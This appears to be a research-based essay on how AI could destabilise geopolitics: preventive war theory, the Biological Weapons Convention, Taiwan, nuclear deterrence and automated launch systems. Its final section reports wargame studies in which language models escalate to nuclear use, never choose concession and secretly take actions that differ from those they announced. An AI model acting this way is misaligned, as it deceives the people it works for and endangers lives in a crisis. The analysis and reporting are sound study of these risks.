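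Governments have used much simpler technology to control reproduction by force. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, which aimed to prevent births to people whom officials considered unfit. The US Supreme Court upheld one of these laws in 1927. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people. Japan sterilised about 16,500 people without their consent under a law that lasted from 1948 to 1996. Its Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional in 2024.

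India's government oversaw about eight million sterilisations in one year during the Emergency of 1975–77, many of them under pressure, and voters removed it at the next election. In Xinjiang, where voters cannot remove the government, the official birth rate fell by nearly half between 2017 and 2019. Researchers and former detainees have described forced sterilisations and contraception there, which China denies.

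Democracies and dictatorships both appear in this record, so elections and courts are not enough to protect people, especially unpopular minorities. Embryo screening and gene editing could give officials new ways to decide which children are born. A government could require parents to use them, or withhold benefits from those who refused. Such policies might seem milder than sterilisation and so meet less resistance.

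A government could also reserve genetic enhancement for its supporters or soldiers, though current methods offer little benefit. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by only about 2.5 points. Even much better methods would take some twenty years to produce adults, so enhancement is unlikely to give one state a sudden advantage over another. Unequal access is a slower danger. If only a ruling class could afford or obtain effective enhancement, its children might start with an advantage that other families could not overcome by education or work.

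### The treaty today

The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 member states but still has no binding system of verification. Its members mostly rely on each other's annual declarations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, has a permanent organisation with its own inspectors.

A working group of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has spent nearly four years preparing recommendations for a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had only five days of negotiations left after its August 2026 session. Delegates had made progress on a body to monitor scientific developments but still disagreed about export controls. Some countries wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others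 wanted to keep the right to block dangerous transfers. Compliance and verification were also on the agenda.

*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures should also cover AI-enabled threats and attacks on farming and equipment. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work. AI might help analysts find suspicious patterns in trade records or scientific papers, but it could not give inspectors access to a closed military laboratory.

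Official American findings on biological weapons have become more severe over time. In 2012 the State Department said it was unclear whether Russia had met its obligations, which the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* complained about. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) notes that the 2018 findings covered only Russia and that the 2019 report added other countries. By 2021 the State Department judged that both Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes that violated the treaty. In April 2025 it reported that China was continuing AI-assisted research with possible military uses, and that work in Russia, North Korea and Iran raised concerns, according to The Washington Times (2025).

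Outsiders cannot check most of the intelligence behind these findings, and such intelligence can be badly wrong. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States told the UN that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, which turned out not to exist. Western governments made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, greatly underestimating its biological weapons programme.

Russia makes similar accusations against the West. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of its Security Council, claimed that NATO countries were breaking the treaty through a network of more than 300 laboratories. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) points out that he gave no documented evidence. The treaty lets its members take complaints to the UN Security Council. In 2022 Russia asked the council to investigate American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it. Each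 of the council's permanent members, including Russia, can veto any investigation of itself.

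## Why could an expected shift in power cause a war?

A government that cannot check what its rival is building may start a preventive war, attacking before the rival finishes. Far fewer lawyers and strategists object to a pre-emptive attack, which is launched when an enemy attack seems imminent.

Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. But fear doesn't fully explain a war, because a frightened state can also negotiate. The bargaining theory of war tries to explain why two governments sometimes fail to make a deal even though fighting would leave both worse off.

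### Why rivals fail to make a deal

The political scientist James Fearon set out the theory in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War kills people and destroys property, so the two sides have less to share afterwards than before. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer losses of 10 from the fighting. Each can expect 40 from a war (0.5 × 100 − 10), so both would be better off with any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40. If one side were stronger, it could demand a larger share, but both would still prefer some deals to war.

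Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is private information. A government knows more than its rival about its own forces and its willingness to fight, and it has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 can satisfy them both.

An expected shift in power can cause a war by creating a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain once it has the power to break it. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's work as a standard account of how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

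Fearon also discussed disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a holy site. He thought these mattered less because governments can usually compensate each other in other ways.

### A worked example

Suppose the stakes are worth 10 now and 90 later, because a new technology will make the future much richer. Whoever wins a war takes everything in both periods. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.1 chance later, and war reduces its payoff by 10.

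If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most all 10 available today and nothing later. Fighting later would be worth 0.1 × 90 − 10 = −1, so the rising state can safely ignore its threats. Because peace is worth at most 10, the declining state attacks.

The rising state would like to prevent this. If it would also lose 10 by fighting, it expects 40 from war. It would do better to give its rival 10 today and slightly more than 30 later, which would leave it with nearly 60. But it has only 10 to offer today, and once it was stronger, nothing would force it to hand over the rest.

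The table shows how the choice changes with the cost of war and the consequences of waiting.

| Cost of war to the declining state | If it waits | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | It loses its bargaining power | 40 | At most 10 | Fight |
| 60 | It loses its bargaining power | −10 | At most 10 | Wait |
| 60 | The rising state subjugates it, which it values at −50 | −10 | At most −40 | Fight |

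The last row assumes that losing today's war does not also lead to subjugation. If it did, fighting would be worth −35, only slightly better than waiting, and any war that cost more than 65 would be worse than waiting. The assumption is more plausible for a limited war than for an all-out one.

The size of the shift matters too. If war cost 10 and the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 0.5 to 0.45, its later bargaining position would be worth 30.5. Adding today's 10, peace could be worth 40.5, just enough to prevent war. A slow decline may therefore be safer than a sudden one, because the two sides can bargain again after each small change.

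A rising state could also make an attack less likely by reducing what its rival could gain from war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) applies the theory to trade wars and finds that a rising state may keep a wasteful trade barrier for this reason. In the example, cutting the later stakes from 90 to just under 30 would remove the declining state's reason to attack. But the rising state would then get less than 30 itself, so it would accept the cut only if it expected war to do it more than about 20 worth of damage. A government could similarly try to reassure a rival by developing AI more slowly than it could, but it would have to give up a lot of growth.

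### How AI fits the theory

Governments are likely to have a lot of private information about AI. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show which algorithms it runs or how capable the best unreleased model is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. Two governments might therefore each enter a confrontation expecting to win.

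A government with a secret advantage may also struggle to prove it. If it shows its rival a new cyberweapon, the rival can study the weapon and prepare a defence. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to very fast AI progress, warns that a state might start a war because it cannot use such an advantage on a small scale without revealing it.

More information would not always make war less likely. If China learned for certain that the United States was six months from superintelligence, the two governments would agree on who was ahead, but China would have a stronger reason to attack. Openness reduces the risk of miscalculation but can make a commitment problem more obvious.

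That commitment problem could be unusually severe. States keep many promises because they expect to deal with each other again, and because breaking their word may bring sanctions or retaliation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to fear either. Patell and Guest add that penalties might deter the state less as it grew richer, because a sum that is enormous today could be trivial after years of explosive growth.

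Even a president who sincerely promises restraint may become more ambitious once the country is able to dominate its rivals. No government has ever had that much power over its rivals, so a government's past behaviour would be a poor guide to how it would act.

Patell and Guest are not convinced that a decisive advantage is possible, and this uncertainty makes the problem easier to manage. A rival might doubt that the advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. It might also expect to catch up. If waiting in the last row of the table led to subjugation only some of the time, and the state otherwise got nothing later, it would attack only if it thought the chance of subjugation was above 40%. That figure depends on invented numbers, but reassurance that a rival only partly believes could still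 prevent a war.

Private ownership of the leading companies might not reassure rival states. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A breakthrough at a private company could therefore alarm the Chinese government even if the US government had no control over the model.

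Some disputes about AI would also be hard to settle by compromise. If one government insists that nobody should build superintelligence and another is determined to build it, no partial agreement would satisfy either. And leaders do not always act rationally or in their country's interest. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* notes that a dictator who hoped to rule with AI instead of human supporters would have less reason to worry about a nuclear war being unpopular.

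### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most detailed study of the question is a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the four variables of the paper's framework from a later version of the study.

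Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. Most leaders may also be unwilling to start a war over a technology they have not seen. Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about its other dangers but less inclined to attack.

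Leaders also have to believe that a preventive measure would work. They could restrict chip exports, steal the rival's models, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a successful raid might miss copies of the model weights stored elsewhere, and it would not erase what the surviving researchers know. But an attack that delayed the rival by only six months could look worthwhile to a government that expected to take the lead in that time.

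The third variable is cost, and between nuclear powers it could be enormous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for how much a successful nuclear first strike must be worth before a state would risk one:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage if it does retaliate, and I is the fixed cost of acting. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 0.5, success must be worth at least 1,020 to justify acting. If π falls to 0.1, success must be worth at least 9,100.

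The same paper finds that the prospect of disaster does not discourage a race to deploy AGI in this way. A state makes nuclear war less likely by not attacking, but in the model, staying out of the AI race does nothing to stop a rival from causing a catastrophe. Fear of disaster could therefore keep two states from attacking each other without slowing their race to deploy AGI.

Finally, leaders are more willing to fight now if they think conflict is inevitable. They may expect the rival to attack once it is stronger, or to make demands they could not accept. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War and still trade heavily, so neither has an obvious reason to think war is certain, though a crisis could quickly give them one.

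An attack becomes likely only when leaders hold several of these beliefs at once. In a passage that Clark quotes, the RAND researchers describe leaders who expect an irrevocable shift that would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. Those leaders must also think that force could prevent the shift without causing a general war. If four such beliefs were independent and leaders had a 50% chance of holding each one, they would hold all four only one time in sixteen. But the beliefs are not independent, because clear signs of an intelligence explosion could strengthen several of them at once.

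Burdette and Demelash also found that a government is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This makes sense because a government that already has AGI knows that it works and could use it to plan the attack and limit the retaliation. A government that is behind would have to attack a stronger enemy on the basis of a forecast. In the American debate of 1945–50, too, the officers who wanted a preventive war served the country that was ahead. If a rival discovers a programme six months before completion, the greater danger might come a year later, when the builder sees the rival catching up.

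### Reasons to think the risk is higher

Patell and Guest put Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range of opinion, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both assumptions are correct, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States finishes building superintelligence.

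Fear of nuclear retaliation might not stop China from attacking. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival could prefer a limited attack to permanent insecurity, because the victim might not respond with nuclear weapons. Whether this is rational depends mainly on how bad the rival thinks subjugation would be. Suppose a limited attack lowers the rival's payoff by 60, or by 1,000 if it leads to nuclear war, with the other numbers as in the last row of the table. A state that values subjugation at −50 should attack only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 3%, but this threshold rises to about 51% for a state that values subjugation at −500.

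Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even though the missiles would have given the Soviet Union much less than a decisive advantage. President John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war was between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to take such a risk over AI if the other side's systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

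China would probably notice a coming shift in power toward the United States. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that China is good at espionage and that American security is unlikely to stop it from following technical progress inside American projects. He therefore expects China to judge fairly accurately whether American superintelligence would disempower it. This raises the risk of war if the United States really is about to gain a decisive advantage, but lowers it if the fear is unfounded.

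Delaney also suggests that China might misjudge the danger because its influential people are more likely than America's to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they may see little reason to act until late in the process, and then have to decide in a hurry. The RAND essay is more sceptical about spying, arguing that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A nuclear programme has a few such points, such as the first enrichment of uranium to weapons grade.

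Some American analysts now discuss preventive attacks openly. In August 2026 CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes urged the US government to study how it could stop China from reaching AGI first if China made a surprise breakthrough. The options he listed ranged from diplomacy and theft to strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before the AGI was complete. He acknowledged that strikes could lead to a general war. He also wanted agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify a strike.

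William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea of striking data centres because of what they might do in the future "the height of recklessness". Stokes proposed only planning for a strike, and governments plan for many wars they never fight. But Chinese officials can read such proposals and may conclude that they need to protect their data centres or prepare to retaliate.

Clark concludes from the RAND study that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. He still thinks most people would find it crazy not to tell them. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* also favours telling leaders, because a plan that depends on their ignorance could easily fail. If an intelligence explosion began, they would probably find out anyway, having had no time to think about it.

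Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is reasonable as long as leaders doubt that AGI will transform the balance of power. But the estimate depends heavily on what a few people believe, so it could become outdated within months.

### Taiwan

A war over AI might start in Taiwan rather than with an attack on an American or Chinese data centre. China claims the island, and the United States has never said clearly whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. The island also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those in American AI data centres. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would increase the chance of a crisis there turning into a war.

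A blockade of Taiwan would let China slow American AI development without attacking American territory. In Burdette and Demelash's terms, it might look like a preventive strategy with less severe consequences for China than bombing data centres in Virginia or Texas. It would also hurt Chinese AI developers less than American ones, because American export controls already limit Chinese developers' access to the best chips from Taiwanese factories.

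A blockade would take effect slowly, however. American companies could keep using the chips they already have, and better algorithms could get more out of them. If an intelligence explosion were under way, cutting off new chips might not be enough to stop it. A blockade would also hurt China's own economy, which depends on imported chips and seaborne trade.

Invading Taiwan to capture its chip factories looks even less promising. The factories need specialised machines, spare parts and software from the United States, Europe and Japan, as well as thousands of skilled engineers. Fighting could destroy the equipment, and foreign suppliers would probably stop maintaining anything that survived.

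Building chip factories outside Taiwan would eventually make the island a less tempting target. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, has started making advanced chips in Arizona. But while the new factories are being built, China can see that a blockade will hurt the United States less each year. This creates a small version of the commitment problem, because a government that might want to use that leverage has a reason to use it early. The effect may be modest, since China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race and its leaders have many other reasons to wait or attack.

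### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons since the 1940s. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another state that had no nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do so if the two had fought before, if their foreign policies differed widely, or if the country with the programme was highly autocratic. An expected shift in power was not enough on its own to lead to an attack, since most states did not try to bomb every country that started a programme.

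Israel's attacks on nuclear reactors fit this pattern well. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. Syria did not retaliate. Such attacks can also backfire. After losing Osirak, Iraq began a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium.

Other governments considered attacks but held back. American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. That artillery gave North Korea a strong deterrent before it had a usable nuclear arsenal. As the theory predicts, the prospect of heavy losses can prevent an attack even when a government fears that its rival will grow stronger.

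The 2025 attacks on Iran are a harder test. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. On 22 June American bombers hit three of the main nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, apparently after giving a warning, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

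Most of the conditions in the RAND framework were present. Israel expected a nuclear-armed Iran to be far more dangerous, and Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades. Attacking had also become less risky, because Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah in 2024. Neither side could easily trust the other's promises, because Iran had hidden nuclear sites from inspectors and the United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied.

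The Iranian case suggests that AI programmes could be less safe from attack than they look. American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, so uncertainty about the threshold did not prevent an attack. Iran's official claim that its programme was peaceful also gave it little protection, although Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state being attacked for "ostensibly harmless activity".

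The results were less encouraging for an attacker. After the June war, inspectors could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The bombing did not settle the conflict, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In March, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These attacks were part of a wider war and were not meant to stop anyone from developing AGI, but they showed that commercial data centres can become military targets.

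These cases are most informative about states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but both of the countries leading in AI could. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads and the United States has several thousand. The closest precedent is from 1969, when Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear facilities during a border conflict. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had a very small arsenal, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

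## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

In 1969 China could have retaliated against a Soviet nuclear attack only if some of its few bombs had survived. Strategists call the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack second-strike capability. Nuclear deterrence depends on it, because a government has little to gain from attacking if it expects retaliation however well its attack goes.

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. If it destroys all of those weapons, it is a disarming strike. AI could weaken deterrence by making a disarming strike possible, by stopping the missiles that survive one, or by cutting leaders off from their weapons. It could also do harm if leaders merely believed a rival could do these things.

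### What has to survive

The United States, Russia and China each divide their nuclear weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. An attacker knows where the missile silos are. Bombers on alert can take off within minutes, but are easy to destroy on the ground. Submarines are the hardest to find. The United States has fourteen that carry long-range nuclear missiles, and several are normally at sea. Each typically carries about 90 warheads, so an attacker who missed one submarine could still lose dozens of cities. Russia, China and North Korea also put missiles on large trucks, which can leave their bases in a crisis and hide in forests or tunnels.

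The weapons also depend on command and control, the people and equipment that turn a decision into a launch. A missile that survives an attack is useless if its crew never receives the order. Satellites and radars scan for incoming missiles, leaders decide what to do, and crews use codes to check that an order is genuine.

In his 2025 essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon uses North Korea to show how well a second-strike capability can protect a weak state. The country has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, a state that weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. North Korea's own nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival unless it also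 had a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence.

### Finding hidden launchers

AI could make submarines easier to find by combining faint signals from many underwater sensors, drones and satellites. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could find an adversary's nuclear weapons this way and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether he is right. AI can only analyze signals that reach a sensor, and physics limits how far the sound of a submarine's engine carries through churning seawater.

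AI could also search satellite images for missile trucks much faster than human analysts can. But an attacker would still have to track every truck continuously or have weapons close by, because a missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In that time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres, if the terrain let it drive in any direction.

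The United States and its allies flew roughly 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers in the Gulf War of 1991 without one confirmed success. Sensors are much better now, but Iraq was also a far weaker opponent than China or Russia, and its launchers did not carry nuclear weapons.

Defenders can make the search harder with decoys and unpredictable movement. A commander who chooses routes by tossing a coin leaves no pattern for an AI system to learn. Fearon also mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes within their own territory, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. He cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike.

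Fearon's main objection is that the attacker could not test the whole plan against the real enemy. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work correctly at almost the same moment. A simulation might give a 99% chance of success, but leaders would have no good way to check that figure before risking their cities on it.

Some weapons scientists are more worried. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that the United States could modify its present systems to protect them from every weakness AI might find. They would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, including some the country has developed but never deployed, though they accept that this could start an arms race. They wrote the paper for Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory that would gain from the investment they recommend. Even so, their remedy is similar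 to Fearon's, which would also give a defender so many options that no single breakthrough could defeat them all.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

AI might improve missile defence by distinguishing warheads from decoys and assigning interceptors to targets. But a defence against nuclear weapons has to be almost perfect. If 200 warheads survive a first strike and the defence stops 95% of them, 10 get through. The table also shows the chance that at least one gets through, assuming each interception succeeds or fails independently.

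| Warheads fired in retaliation | Average number that get through a 95% defence | Chance that at least one does | Average number that get through a 99% defence | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 2 | 87% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 26% | 0.06 | 6% |

To have a 90% chance of stopping all 200 warheads, the defence would have to stop each one about 99.95% of the time. Assuming independence may also make the defence look more effective than it is, because a decoy that fools one interceptor could fool them all.

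The bottom row shows why missile defence alarms rivals even when it could not stop a full attack. A country with 600 warheads would have only 6 left after a first strike that destroyed 99% of them. A defence with a 95% chance of intercepting each warhead would have about a 74% chance of stopping all six. Missile defence is therefore most useful after a first strike, whatever its owner intends. In 2025 President Trump announced a national missile defence system called Golden Dome, which Russia and China have condemned for this reason.

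Defenders have plenty of countermeasures, many of which don't require advanced AI. They can build more missiles, add decoys, or use hypersonic weapons, which change course in flight. If missiles stopped working altogether, Fearon thinks a government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's country, as criminals smuggle drugs. He notes that worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances to a coastal target. These countermeasures would preserve deterrence, but a bomb hidden in a foreign port could be stolen or go off by accident.

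### Disabling command systems

An attacker might block the order to fire nuclear weapons without touching the weapons, either by hacking communications or by killing the leaders who can give the order. The weapons themselves are hard to hack. Goldstein and Salib point out that they are not networked and can work with technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise. Communications are a more promising target, because leaders need some way to reach submarines and missile crews.

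Governments can keep these systems off the internet, use printed tables of random codes, and maintain several separate ways to send an order. Britain goes further by keeping orders aboard its missile submarines, where a hacker cannot block them. Each prime minister writes a letter telling the commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and each of these submarines carries a copy in a safe.

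The loss of communications would also be temporary, as Fearon points out. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. A successful hack would be most dangerous when combined with a counterforce attack, because it could give the attacker a few extra hours to hunt for launchers.

### Would a lead of months be enough?

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months could be decisive, because an intelligence explosion might compress decades of military progress into a very short time. He compares the result to the Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had a technological lead of twenty or thirty years over Iraq and defeated its army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The comparison is less helpful for disarming a nuclear power, because the coalition failed to find and destroy Iraq's mobile missiles.

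Fearon and Aschenbrenner differ most over how quickly an idea becomes a working weapon. An AI system might design a submarine-hunting drone in an afternoon, but a country would still have to build factories, make the drones, deploy them and train its military to use them. Fearon expects this to take long enough for the other side to respond, while Aschenbrenner expects AI and robots to speed up the manufacturing as well.

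Defenders also face long delays. Generous and colleagues note that the first of a new class of American missile submarines, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. But within days, a frightened government could send more of its existing submarines to sea, move its missile trucks out of their bases and put bombers on alert. These measures would probably defeat a plan that depended on a lead of a few months, provided the government noticed the danger.

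*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that a decisive advantage may depend on being many steps ahead of a rival, not on reaching a particular level of AI first. If so, a small lead would be worth little, and a rival that could steal the leader's models might never fall far enough behind.

The strongest objection to Fearon is that we may know too little to judge what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that we cannot discuss policy at all if we assume superintelligence can do anything physics allows. He admits that some capabilities would defeat his argument, such as reliable mind control of the people who operate the weapons. His case is strong for AI that is very good at engineering and analysis, but weaker for systems far beyond human understanding. Aschenbrenner's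 confidence is even harder to justify, because his scenario requires every part of an untested attack to work.

Deterrence would also protect less than it might seem. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country with AGI might win many such wars without disarming its nuclear rivals. It could then become much more powerful abroad while its rivals' homelands stayed safe from invasion.

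### How fear could start a nuclear war

A government can become dangerous merely because it fears losing its second-strike capability. If its weapons can survive an attack, it can wait to see whether a warning of incoming missiles is correct before retaliating. But a government that expects to lose its weapons within minutes may believe that waiting would leave it unable to retaliate.

Suppose a government would suffer 100 units of harm from launching on a false alarm, because it would start a nuclear war for nothing. If its weapons are secure, waiting through a real attack would do it only 1 unit more harm than launching at once, so it should launch only if it is more than 99% sure that the attack is real. If it fears a disarming strike, it might put the extra harm from waiting at 100 units, which lowers the threshold to 50%. At 300 units, the threshold falls to 25%. These numbers are invented,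 but the threshold falls as the expected harm from waiting rises, whether or not the fear is justified.

The danger increases when both sides reason like this. Each knows the other has become quicker to launch, which gives it another reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect nuclear powers in this position to move towards hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI somewhat improves its prospects. He is more worried about this mutual fear during an intense crisis or at the start of a war.

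Leaders' efforts to protect their weapons could also make an accident more likely. As far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch in the United States. If AI-guided drones could kill the president, the government might authorize more people to order a launch. That would make retaliation more certain, but more people could then make a terrible mistake.

### Machines in the chain of command

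Even if every weapon stayed safe, AI could change how people decide to use them. Leaders already have little time to decide, because a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive and one from a nearby submarine can take less than 15 minutes. Faster conventional weapons and cyberattacks could force leaders to make more decisions at that speed, with less time to call the other side.

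Leaders who are short of time may rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. An AI system might have recognised the error, or it might have produced a persuasive explanation of why a real attack would involve only five missiles. It would have had few real attacks to learn from, and an enemy might have found a way to deceive it.

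Delegation goes further, because the machine then acts without human approval. The best precedent is the Soviet system known as Perimeter, or the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but left the final step to people.

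Perimeter might have made a mistaken launch less likely in some crises. A leader who trusted it to retaliate after his death had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. If the sensors had failed, the decision to launch would have depended on the judgement of a few officers who could not reach their superiors.

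Weaker nuclear powers may find automation especially tempting. Goldstein and Salib describe a system that would launch unless leaders cancelled the launch at regular intervals with a secret code. If leaders had to do this every day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fault each time, each country's system would have about a 1% chance of causing an accidental nuclear war over thirty years.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises are valuable, but outsiders cannot easily verify them, and they do not stop AI from choosing which information and options a leader sees.

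### Language models in wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, is the best-known early experiment on how large language models behave in simulated crises. It tested five models, now several generations old, in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination of model and scenario. In each game, eight copies of the same model each controlled an invented country for fourteen simulated days. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

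*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

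The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of games | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of the games, but far fewer games ended in all-out nuclear war. Only one model deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident added by the game escalated a choice that was already extreme. More worryingly, no model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

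GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A model that looks restrained in one test may behave very differently under time pressure. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

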